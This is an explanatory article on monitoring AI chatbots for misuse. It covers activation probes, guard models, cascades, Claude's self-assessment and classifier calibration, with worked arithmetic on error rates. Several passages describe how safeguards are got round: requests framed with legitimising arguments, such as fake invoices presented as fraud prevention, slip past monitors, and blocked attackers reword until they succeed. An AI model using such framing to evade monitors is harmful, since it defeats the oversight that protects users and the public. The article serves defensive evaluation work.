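| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 31% |
| Small neural probe, end of the request | 36% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |
| Word-count classifier | 24% |
| Sentence embedding with a linear classifier | 33% |
| Sentence embedding with a small neural network | 35% |
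| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |

Reading activations at the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues had located the judgement of harm, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the models' refusals did in 13 of the 15 models and more in none. Despite its 36%, the small neural probe was clearly better than the refusals in only two models and clearly worse in two others. The probes did about as well as the embedding classifiers, which had no access to the model's activations. For this purpose, the activations at that position therefore held little information that a small outside network couldn't get from the words.

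### Why the better monitor follows the refusal

Latent Guard did much better just before the reply, though model by model the median gain over the refusals was 7 points, less than the 12 between the two medians in the table. Mishra and colleagues attribute the gain to a closer reading of the model's decision to refuse. Their evidence comes from prompts on which two models disagree. Suppose model A refuses a prompt and model B answers it. If both monitors judge only the text, and judge it alike, then over many such prompts they can't both match their own model's behaviour. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC of A's monitor in predicting A's refusals on these prompts, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B. The statistic

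$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

is then zero, and it is positive when each monitor follows its own model. On a separate set of prompts, the median for Latent Guard was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. For comparison, the model's probability of opening with a refusal, which is a direct measure of its plan, scored 0.45.

The same pattern held for all 38 monitors on the reworded prompts. Monitors with $\Pi$ of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points over the refusals, and those with $\Pi$ of 0.25 or more gained between 4 and 10. Extra training on harm labels made the probes just before the reply worse, and the linear probe fell from 8 points above the refusals to 2.5 below. This drop is hard to explain if the probe was detecting harm, but it would make sense if the probe had been following the model's decision and the new examples pulled it away.

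Such a monitor can still outperform the model's refusals because it gives a score rather than a yes or no, so it can catch requests that the model nearly declined. But it is likely to fail when the model is fully willing to help. When one prompt presented a request about creating fake invoices as fraud prevention, Google's Gemma-3-12B explained the techniques, and neither Latent Guard nor Llama Guard 3 flagged the prompt. Of 750 requests with this kind of legitimising argument, three closely examined models each answered between 366 and 568 that neither tool flagged.

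Part of the gain also comes from the team counting a reply as a refusal only if it contained one of a list of stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently. The 32% figure therefore understates how safely the models behaved, so the monitors' advantage is smaller and the failure at the end of the request is worse.

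### How far the result extends

The result depends heavily on the mixture of prompts, which the researchers chose. When requests included a legitimising argument, the models refused only 5%, and most of the monitors caught more, up to 26% for those at the end of the request. When requests used slang, misspellings or similar changes, the models refused 65%, and most monitors at the end of the request caught less. A service whose abusers mostly argue that their requests are legitimate could therefore benefit from a probe that looks useless in the overall average.

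Real traffic may differ from the test in other ways. Every harmful prompt was a reworded benchmark request, with no earlier messages or reply. The models were fairly small and ran without the system prompts that companies give their chatbots. The probes were simple and read a single token, so the results don't cover probes that combine evidence from many tokens. Each model's threshold was based on only about 24 harmless prompts, so small differences between monitors mean little.

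Mishra and colleagues found one exception, in harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a request for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. When they set the threshold using only these prompts, probes trained on 2,000 examples of each kind caught about 50 percentage points more harmful prompts than the models' refusals did. But for the linear probe at the end of the request, this threshold mostly moved the false alarms to harmless questions in jailbreak wrapping. The probe flagged 59% of those questions, while the models refused 4%.

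The comparison also treats the monitor as a replacement for the refusal, whereas a company would run both. Just before the reply, Latent Guard flagged about 18% of the harmful prompts that counted as answered. Added to the refusals, it would bring the total caught to

$$0.32 + 0.68 \times 0.18 \approx 0.44.$$

The share of harmless prompts refused or flagged would then rise from 4.5% to between 4.5% and 9%, depending on how much the two sets overlap. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what a flag triggers. The finding counts most strongly against using a simple probe as an independent check on a model. Llama Guard 3 was better suited to that role. It caught more than the models' own refusals did for nine models and less for two, although its training data may have included some of the public prompts in the test.

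### Cascades

A cascade saves money by running a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap one finds suspicious. If the cheap check costs $c_1$ per conversation, the expensive one $c_2$, and a share $q$ of conversations goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

$$c_1 + q\,c_2.$$

Suppose a probe adds 0.1% to the compute needed for a reply, a large guard model adds 25%, and the probe sends 5% of traffic to the guard model. The average overhead is then 1.35%, and only users whose messages reach the guard model have to wait for it.

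The rates at which the two stages flag conversations multiply. If the probe sends 95% of harmful conversations to the guard model, and the guard model flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. If the probe also sends on 5% of harmless conversations, and the guard model wrongly flags 2% of those, the false-alarm rate is only 0.1%. The operator can therefore set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms there, because they use little compute and no user sees them. The guard model can't catch a harmful conversation that the first stage misses. If the first stage is a probe that mostly tracks whether the chatbot will refuse, a harmful request that the chatbot would answer may never reach the guard model.

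Anthropic trained its 2025 Constitutional Classifiers on examples that language models wrote from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to restrict. Their successor, introduced early in 2026, is a cascade. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes it as more reliable at catching bad prompts and dramatically cheaper. The filters on Fable 5 extend the company's earlier classifiers, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description of these filters as AI systems separate from the main model.

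Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* gives figures for the expense that companies are trying to avoid. An earlier Anthropic safeguard, presumably the 2025 classifiers, raised computing costs by about 24%, and OpenAI's safeguards can take up to 16% of its computing capacity. Taken literally, the first percentage is relative to the original cost, while the second is a share of the total. A 24% increase is $0.24/1.24$, or about 19%, of the new total, so the gap between the companies is smaller than it looks. OpenAI's figure is also a maximum, not an average.

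### Self-assessment

Anthropic's newest method adds less than 2% overhead because Claude does the classifying itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which Anthropic had been running since June 2026 and announced that October. After Claude finishes a reply, the software adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. The user never sees the instruction or Claude's answer, and neither is part of the conversation Claude reads for its next reply.

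The cache saves computation because it still holds the whole conversation from writing the reply, so Claude has to process only the new instruction and write the assessment. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) puts the output at about ten tokens. That is very short for a verdict and a sentence of explanation, so Claude presumably includes the explanation only when it finds something to explain.

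According to 凤凰网, Anthropic taught Claude the format and the rules in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Anthropic trained Claude to reproduce only the assessments, not the user messages and replies before them, so that it wouldn't pick up harmful content from the examples. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens those that score well. The score depended on correct formatting, the right verdict, category and subcategory, whether Claude had correctly noted a refusal, and how close its priority rating was to the stronger model's.

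On Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that Anthropic's reference classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues describe the reference classifier as a stronger model with a prompt. The 78% and 94% therefore measure agreement between two classifiers, not the share of harmful conversations that self-assessment catches.

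Recall measured against the yardstick can differ widely from true recall. Suppose there are 100 harmful conversations, and the yardstick flags 80 of them along with 20 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 78 of the 100 conversations the yardstick flagged, so its measured recall is 78%. At worst, those 78 include all 20 harmless conversations and self-assessment has caught only 58 harmful ones, a true recall of 58%. At best, all 78 are harmful and self-assessment also flags the 20 harmful conversations the yardstick missed, a true recall of 98%.

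The 1% is uncertain for the same reason. When self-assessment correctly flags something the yardstick missed, the comparison counts it as a false alarm. Such cases may well occur, since Zhang and colleagues say the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. The comparison may also be biased in the opposite direction. If the yardstick resembles the model that wrote the training assessments, some of the agreement arises because self-assessment learned to imitate that model, including its mistakes.

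Agreement improved greatly with model size. 凤凰网 reports that at a 1% false-alarm rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% and the largest 96%. The 96% is well above the 78% for Fable 5, so the two figures probably come from different tests. In another experiment, Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, and the share caught in the missing category hardly fell, to about 90% according to Prothom Alo. Claude can draw on what it learned about fraud from the rest of its training, whereas a classifier that learns a fixed list of categories would have no label for such cases.

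### Why the verdict goes to offline review

Self-assessment doesn't block anything. Business Today reports that it covers much of Claude's traffic and every Claude model since Fable 5, and that Anthropic still relies on its existing classifiers to stop harmful replies as they happen. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 protections had already listed real-time classifiers and offline monitoring as separate safeguards.

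Self-assessment is less suited to live blocking, partly because it begins only when the reply is complete. A false-alarm rate of 1% would also be high for a block. When Anthropic tried self-assessment as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网, because attackers who are blocked learn that their wording has failed and can try another.

Offline, the system can also combine many weak signals. Every night it groups the flags by customer organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to Anthropic's safety team. In August 2026 this uncovered more than 100,000 violations involving child sexual abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the American clearing house for such cases. In September it found a group that was using Claude to write scripts for romance and investment scams. Repeated violations are much easier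 to detect this way than a single dangerous question, because a classifier that misses half of a customer's violations can still flag that customer thousands of times.

O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a model is a poor judge of an answer it has just written. A small outside classifier understands less, but it has not already been influenced by whatever persuaded the chatbot to cooperate. If a prompt has convinced Claude that an attack on a hospital's network is an authorised exercise, that false story is still in the conversation Claude then assesses. O'Shei expects companies to keep separate controls alongside the self-checks.

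Mishra and colleagues' results partly support this objection, since the internal monitors that worked best shared the model's blind spots. But their monitors read activations before the reply, whereas Claude is trained to assess itself, is directly instructed to do so, and can take its own reply into account. A model may recognise from the instructions it has just written that it has helped with something harmful, even if the request looked innocent.

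Testing this would require separate figures for the harmful conversations that Claude refused and those it answered. Mishra and colleagues cite Karne (2026), who found that guard models and internal monitors flag refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. If Claude had refused 70 of every 100 conversations that the yardstick flagged, and self-assessment had caught all 70, an overall figure of 78% would mean that self-assessment caught only 8 of the 30 that Claude answered.

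## Measured error rates and what they mean on real traffic

An accuracy figure doesn't show whether a classifier's errors are mostly harmless text it flagged or harmful text it missed. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators and found similar accuracy for Google's Gemma-2-9B (83%) and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini (85%). But Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 6% and missed 25%.

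### Ten models on the same items

Hu tested every model on the same 198–200 items from each of seven public benchmarks. About half of the items were harmful. The benchmarks include jailbreak prompts, veiled hostility towards minorities, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table shows each model's average over the benchmarks. For the four guard models at the bottom, Hu left out a benchmark of everyday moral judgements, which those models were not built to detect.

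| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly everything, including a sentence about coming out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B did not flag a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The guard models raised fewer false alarms on average than the general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed a third of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed half. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and many of the items it missed fall outside that policy. WildGuard and Aegis look more balanced,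 but each was tested partly on a benchmark that overlaps its training data.

The general-purpose models' error rates also depend on details of the prompt, which told the models to answer "(A)" to flag an item and "(B)" to pass it. When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false-alarm rate on the harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell from 97% to 33%. On the moral judgements, OLMo's false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%, and the share of harmful items it missed fell from 80% to 2%. Some of the models' apparent caution or laxity is therefore a bias toward one letter. Rewording the instructions had less effect, and left the direction of error unchanged in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

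The test is too small to measure very low error rates. Each guard model judged about 600 harmless items, so Llama Guard 3's 4.8% false positive rate has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points either way. A classifier with a true rate of 0.1% would flag, on average, less than one of the 600.

### Newer guard models and the choice of harmless text

The four guard models in that table date from 2024. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 models, several of them newer, on 43,393 harmful and 35,938 harmless texts. They published recall and precision but no false-alarm rates. These follow from the other figures:

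$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \frac{43{,}393}{35{,}938}$$

For Qwen3Guard, with recall of 84.0% and precision of 68.8%, the result is 46%. The next table shows the same calculation for some of the others.

| Model | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 16% | 46% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B, "unsafe" label only | 53% | 7% |
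| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | 23% | 31% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 31% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 67% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 75% | 7% |

A chart in the same paper implies different false-alarm rates for most of the models, such as 27% for Llama Guard 4. The rates above are more likely to be right, because the published recall, precision and accuracy are all consistent with them.

Qwen3Guard has two rows because it can label a text "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as a flag, which put the model at the top of their ranking. If only "unsafe" counts, it has the same false-alarm rate as gpt-oss-safeguard and still catches about twice as many harmful texts. Most of the gap between Qwen3Guard's 84% recall and gpt-oss-safeguard's 25% therefore comes from Qwen3Guard flagging more readily, though it is also better at distinguishing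 harmful texts from harmless ones in this comparison.

The paper ranks models by recall, arguing that a miss is worse than a false alarm. A program that flagged everything would rank first. It would also beat eight of the 14 models on F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Because 54.7% of the test set is harmful, the program would have a precision of 54.7% and an F1 of 0.71.

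The study has enough harmless texts to measure a false-alarm rate precisely, but they are a poor sample of what people send to chatbots. All come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text, and count as harmless because Perspective API scored them at 0.5 or below. About 79% scored above 0.3. A Perspective score estimates the share of people who would call a text toxic, so a third or more of readers might object to many of these texts. A guard model that flags them may be following a stricter policy than the 0.5 cutoff.

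The same Qwen3Guard model raises far fewer false alarms on ordinary text. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested it on five nominally harmless datasets and also counted "controversial" as a flag. The false-alarm rate averaged about 0.2%, compared with the earlier 46%. Llama Guard 3 averaged below 0.1%, compared with 4.8% on Hu's harder items. Both sets of results are valid, but a false-alarm rate means little without a description of the harmless text used to measure it.

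Real traffic probably falls between these extremes. *PGuard* (2026) presents a guard for models that handle images as well as text. Versions of this guard intercepted 3.7–5.1% of harmless real-world text queries on average, a smaller share than either version of Qwen3Guard in the comparison.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tested many of the current guard models on more realistic harmless text. Of its 7,232 prompts, 5,083 are messages that real users typed into a public chatbot demo, and only about 7% of those are toxic. The company describes its analysis as independent, though it did the work with Nvidia, which makes several of the models tested. The benchmark reports recall and the share of safe prompts allowed separately, and concludes that no model is best for every product, since some catch more unsafe prompts but also block more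 safe ones.

Its headline number is less useful because it averages F1 over three datasets with different shares of harmful prompts. A classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would have an F1 of 0.86 on the dataset where 44% of prompts are unsafe, but 0.65 on the chatbot demo's prompts. The classifier is equally good on both, but a larger share of the demo's prompts are harmless, so a larger share of its flags are wrong.

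### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a company has a million conversations, of which 0.1% are harmful, and a classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. Anthropic reported the same false-alarm rate for Claude's self-assessment, measured against another classifier. Of the 1,000 harmful conversations, the classifier flags 800. Of the 999,000 harmless ones, it flags 9,990. Its precision is

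$$\frac{800}{800 + 9{,}990} \approx 7.4\%,$$

so about 13 of every 14 flags are false. In general, with base rate $\pi$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

Even if the classifier caught all 1,000 harmful conversations, precision would rise only to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms would raise precision much more, as the following figures show for the same traffic and 80% recall.

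| False-alarm rate | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 89% |

Precision on this traffic depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which differs widely between tests. With Llama Guard 3's 65.5% recall in Safety-Flag, precision would be about 1.3% if the false-alarm rate were 4.8%, and about 52% if it were 0.06%. A company that planned for the lower rate would hire far too few reviewers if the rate turned out to be 4.8%, because it would get nearly 49,000 flags.

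A precision of 7.4% can still be useful. A reviewer would find a harmful conversation in about every 13 or 14 flagged ones, compared with one in every 1,000 picked at random. But at a minute each, the 10,790 flagged conversations would take about 180 hours to read. If the company blocked them all, it would block 9,990 harmless conversations to stop 800 harmful ones. The flag rate also overstates the rate of harm, since the classifier flags 1.08% of conversations and only 0.1% are harmful.

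### Weighing misses against false alarms

To compare moderators whose errors go in different directions, Hu uses an expected cost per conversation:

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and $\lambda$ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Take a base rate of 5%. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, so that $\lambda = 1$, the costs are:

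- OLMo-2-7B: $0.95 \times 0.098 + 0.05 \times 0.541 \approx 0.120$
- Qwen2.5-32B: $0.95 \times 0.186 + 0.05 \times 0.087 \approx 0.181$

OLMo is cheaper despite missing more than half of the harmful conversations, because harmless ones are 19 times as common. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the order reverses:

- OLMo-2-7B: $0.95 \times 0.098 + 0.05 \times 10 \times 0.541 \approx 0.364$
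- Qwen2.5-32B: $0.95 \times 0.186 + 0.05 \times 10 \times 0.087 \approx 0.220$

The two models' errors are equally bad overall when a miss is about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm ($\lambda \approx 3.7$). When harmful content is rarer, $\lambda$ must be much larger to justify Qwen's extra false alarms. At a base rate of 0.1%, Qwen is the better choice only if a miss is at least 194 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true for help with a weapon, but is much less likely for a swear word.

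Hu concludes that OLMo is the best choice when harmful content is rare. This holds only if the company has to use one of the models in the comparison. With no classifier, FA is 0 and Miss is 1, so the cost is $\pi\lambda$. At a base rate of 5% and $\lambda = 1$, that is 0.05, less than half of OLMo's cost.

OLMo is not the best option at any base rate or $\lambda$. Suppose the company ran Qwen on a random 53% of conversations and let the rest through unchecked. The false-alarm rate would be about 9.8%, the same as OLMo's, and the miss rate would be about 52%, slightly lower than OLMo's 54%, so this mixture would always cost less than OLMo. The mixture's cost is a weighted average of the costs of using Qwen on everything and using no classifier, so at least one of those two options always costs no more than the mixture.

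To use the formula, a company has to assign a value to $\lambda$. That value depends on what a flag triggers and on the kind of harm, so the company may need a separate calculation for each category of harm.

### What a confidence score means

Some companies want to use the score itself, for example to block anything above 0.95 and send anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a reviewer. This works as intended only if the score is calibrated, which means that a classifier is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which Lek and colleagues used for LLaDA-Guard. For $N$ items sorted into $M$ groups by confidence, it is

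$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of items in group $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that the classifier got right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is its average confidence in them. Suppose it was 95% confident in 60 items and right about 51 of them (85%), and 65% confident in another 40 and right about 26 (65%). The error is then $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$, or 6 percentage points.

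*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration error of nine guard models, meaning the gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy, on a dozen public benchmarks. The lowest average error was 14.4 points for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4 for replies (MD-Judge). On one prompt benchmark, WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, more than their accuracy justified. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9 points, so a classifier can sort items well even when its stated confidence is badly off. The study left out commercial services such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint because those services' scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

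A classifier can also be well calibrated and useless. If 5% of traffic is harmful, a program that calls everything harmless with 95% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Similarly, in Hu's test, OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models in the main ranking and by far the highest miss rate. Averages can also hide large errors on either harmful or harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B had an error of 3 points on harmful items and 73 on harmless ones.

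### Temperature scaling

The standard remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling. Let $z$ be the log-odds that an item is unsafe. Without scaling, the score is $\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With scaling, it is

$$p_T = \sigma(z/T),$$

where the temperature $T$ is a single positive number, chosen to make the scores fit a set of labelled examples as well as possible. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. In Hu's test, the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. At a temperature of 9, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62.

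The decisions stay the same because dividing $z$ by a positive number $T$ can't change its sign, so an item that scored above 0.5 still does. The order also stays the same, because an item with a larger $z$ than another also has a larger $z/T$. A company that sends its least confident cases to reviewers will therefore send the same cases in the same order. The scaled scores only give a more realistic estimate of how many of those cases the classifier got wrong.

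This assumes that the company flags at 0.5 or adjusts its threshold to match the rescaled scores. If it blocks at 0.9 and keeps that threshold after scaling with a temperature of 6, many items it used to block will pass. To keep the same decisions, it would have to lower the threshold to about 0.59.

Human review of the least confident cases helps some classifiers much more than others. Hu simulated this review by removing the least confident half of the items and measuring the error rate on the rest. It fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo, which is confidently wrong about many harmful items. Adjusting the temperature can't fix those confident errors. A company with a million conversations also can't have people read half of them, so in practice the gain would be smaller.

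Temperature scaling works best when the labelled examples resemble the traffic. Hu fitted the temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, which cut calibration error to between about a third and a sixth of its former size. Liu and colleagues fitted it on one small benchmark and applied it to the others. WildGuard's average calibration error on prompts fell only from 14.4 to 14.0 points, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1. They also tried a method that needs no labelled examples. It measures which label a guard model favours when its input is blank, then corrects for that bias, which can change the model's decisions. This helped most of the guard models on prompts but raised WildGuard's error to 24.1 points.

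Even a perfectly calibrated score goes wrong if the base rate changes. If harmful and harmless texts each look the same as before but their proportions change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the correct probability $p'$ is given by

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

If a classifier is calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, a score of 0.9 means the odds of harm are 9 to 1 on that set. On traffic where one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the odds for the same score are $9 \times 0.001/0.999$, or about 0.009, so the conversation has less than a 1% chance of being harmful. Most benchmarks contain a far higher share of harmful conversations than real traffic, so a company that reads such a score as "90% likely to be harmful" will be wrong about nearly every conversation that gets it.

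### Why test results may not transfer

The base rate is the easiest difference to correct for, since anyone who knows it can redo the arithmetic. The false-alarm and miss rates can also change. Hu found that ShieldGemma misses far more than it over-flags, and Harsh and colleagues' figures for a smaller version agree. But *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 guard models on the prompts, written-out reasoning and final answers of reasoning models, found that the ShieldGemma models flagged far too much. The policy may explain part of this, because ShieldGemma takes its rule as text with each request and evaluators may have given it different rules. Llama Guard 3 missed more than it over-flagged in both tests.

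Policies also make published figures hard to compare. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports a "multi-policy accuracy" of 43.6% for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, just above the 43.2% for OpenAI's much larger gpt-5-thinking. This measure presumably requires the right answer under several policies at once, so it can't be converted into a miss rate or compared with the 75% of harmful texts that gpt-oss-safeguard missed in Harsh and colleagues' test. Most of the harmful texts in that test are web passages that Perspective rates as toxic, and swearing was the category the model missed most often. It missed only 19% of HarmBench, a set of requests for seriously harmful help.

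A guard model's performance can depend on which chatbot wrote the replies it checks. Liu and colleagues grouped replies to jailbreak prompts by chatbot and found that Llama Guard 3's F1 was 60% on replies from Llama 2 and 91% on replies from Starling. Small samples and differences in how many of each chatbot's replies were harmful may explain some of this gap, but the team also points to training, since some developers trained their guard models on replies from only one family of chatbots.

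Test sets full of difficult cases help find a classifier's weaknesses, but they don't show how often those weaknesses matter. In *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026), a pattern-matching filter scored 73% precision and 69% recall on a small handwritten set that included deliberately tricky cases. The paper warns against reading these as rates for live traffic.

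Traffic also changes after a company tests its classifier. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that act only when they are confident enough and leave other cases alone. In one experiment, the system had to recognise requests outside its scope, which made up 6.25% of the data used to set it up. When their share rose to 30%, precision fell to 75%. Correcting for the new proportions brought precision back to 93.5%, but the system could then act on only 45.5% of requests. This kind of correction doesn't work if the right answers change while the requests look the same, and the company then needs fresh labels. Monitoring was slow to detect such changes, and after 2,000 checks it had detected a change of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time.

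### Estimating errors on live traffic

An operator can estimate precision on its own traffic fairly cheaply by having people who know the policy judge a random sample of flagged conversations. In the example of a million conversations, judging 400 of the 10,790 flags would be enough to put the precision between about 5% and 10%.

Misses are much harder to measure. The 200 harmful conversations that the classifier missed are spread among 989,210 unflagged ones, or one in nearly 5,000. Reviewers who read 3,000 unflagged conversations at random would more likely than not find none. By a common rule of thumb, if a sample of $n$ contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, which here is 0.1%. At that rate there would be 989 misses, so recall could be as low as 45%. Reviewers would need to read about 50,000 unflagged conversations to find ten misses.

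Reviewers' mistakes also become a problem at this scale. If they mislabel one in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, they will report about five false misses for every real one, and recall will appear to be 40% instead of 80%. Reading every apparent miss a second time would remove most of these mistakes with little extra work.

Sampling more heavily where misses are likely also saves work. Suppose 150 of the 200 misses are among the 10,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. If reviewers read a random 2,000 of these, they will find about 30 misses, and multiplying by five gives an estimate of about 150 for the group. The other 50 misses have low scores and are spread among the remaining 979,210 unflagged conversations. The method works well when a classifier gives relatively high scores to the harm it misses, but much less well for a classifier like OLMo.

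An operator can plant test conversations in its traffic and count how many the classifier flags, but this measures recall only on the kinds of harm someone thought to include. Appeals from blocked users reveal some false alarms, but not the ones that users don't appeal.

All these methods except planting and appeals require someone to read users' conversations, which a contract or privacy policy may forbid. For such cases, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) at Microsoft, in *CorrectGuard*, had a second model look at each text and the guard model's verdict and predict whether the verdict was correct. The second model learned from labelled public data, and no human needed to see the live text. To imitate a move to unfamiliar traffic, the team used 13 datasets and always tested the second model on one it hadn't learned from.

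On these datasets, which include jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents or emails, Qwen3Guard missed 46% of the items it should have flagged, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 49% and a small Granite Guardian missed 59%. Their false-alarm rates were 6–10%. GPT-5.4, given ten labelled examples with its instructions, was the most accurate at judging whether a guard model was right. It was correct in 79% of cases for Qwen3Guard, 83% for gpt-oss-safeguard and 84% for Granite Guardian. Assuming that the guard model was always right would have been correct in 68%, 69% and 58% of cases, respectively.

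Once a guard model's verdict is known, predicting whether it is correct is the same task as classifying the text. If a "safe" verdict is wrong, for example, the text is unsafe. These gains therefore mainly show that GPT-5.4 classifies these texts better than three small guard models do. Any mistakes that GPT-5.4 shares with the guard model will go unnoticed.

Faulkner and colleagues also tested whether cheaper models that give a probability could reliably estimate a guard model's overall accuracy. The probabilities were not reliable for this, since the lowest calibration error on unfamiliar datasets was about 21 points. They were more useful for sorting verdicts. One model's probabilities could be used to pick out about 36% of Qwen3Guard's verdicts with an error rate of 10%, compared with 32% for all its verdicts. A company could accept those verdicts and send the rest to a stronger automated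 check. The team recommends this use and advises against using the method to estimate a guard model's overall accuracy.

Some contracts forbid even a second model from reading the text. For these cases, the team converted each text into 3,072 numbers, kept only each number's sign, and added random noise to make the original hard to recover. A small neural network using this data did hardly better than assuming every verdict was correct, with gains of 1 and 3 percentage points for two guard models and a slight loss for Qwen3Guard.

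Ordinary traffic would be even harder for this approach, because most verdicts on it are correct. With Granite Guardian, GPT-5.4's two best versions improved on the simple assumption for 11 of the 13 datasets, and one of the two exceptions was the only entirely harmless dataset. In the example of a million conversations, the classifier makes 10,190 mistakes. If the second model wrongly rejected only 2% of the correct verdicts, it would produce nearly 20,000 false reports of mistakes.

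## Harmless text that gets flagged

Some harmless messages are much more likely to cause false alarms than others. A classifier learns which words go with harm in its training examples, and may then flag harmless messages that contain them. This makes a question about killing a mosquito more likely to be flagged than one about boiling an egg.

### Alarming words

Suppose, with invented figures, that the word "kill" occurs in 8% of the harmful examples in a training set and 0.4% of the harmless ones. If half the examples are harmful, the odds that a text containing the word is harmful are

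$$\frac{0.08}{0.004} = 20,$$

or 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 95%. A classifier could therefore do well in training by flagging every text that contains "kill", without learning anything about who or what the writer wants to kill. In live traffic where one message in 1,000 is harmful, the same word would mean only a 2% chance of harm.

Testers can check whether a classifier relies only on an alarming word by giving it pairs of prompts that both contain the word, one harmful and one harmless. XSTest, a test set that Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, contrasts safe and unsafe prompts in this way. The pairs below are invented in the same style.

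| Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|
| How do I kill a mosquito in my bedroom? | How do I kill my flatmate in his bedroom? |
| How do I shoot a portrait at night? | How do I shoot my neighbour at night? |
| What's the fastest way to blow up a balloon? | What's the fastest way to blow up a bus? |

A classifier that reacts only to "kill", "shoot" and "blow up" flags all six, so it gets one prompt in each pair wrong.

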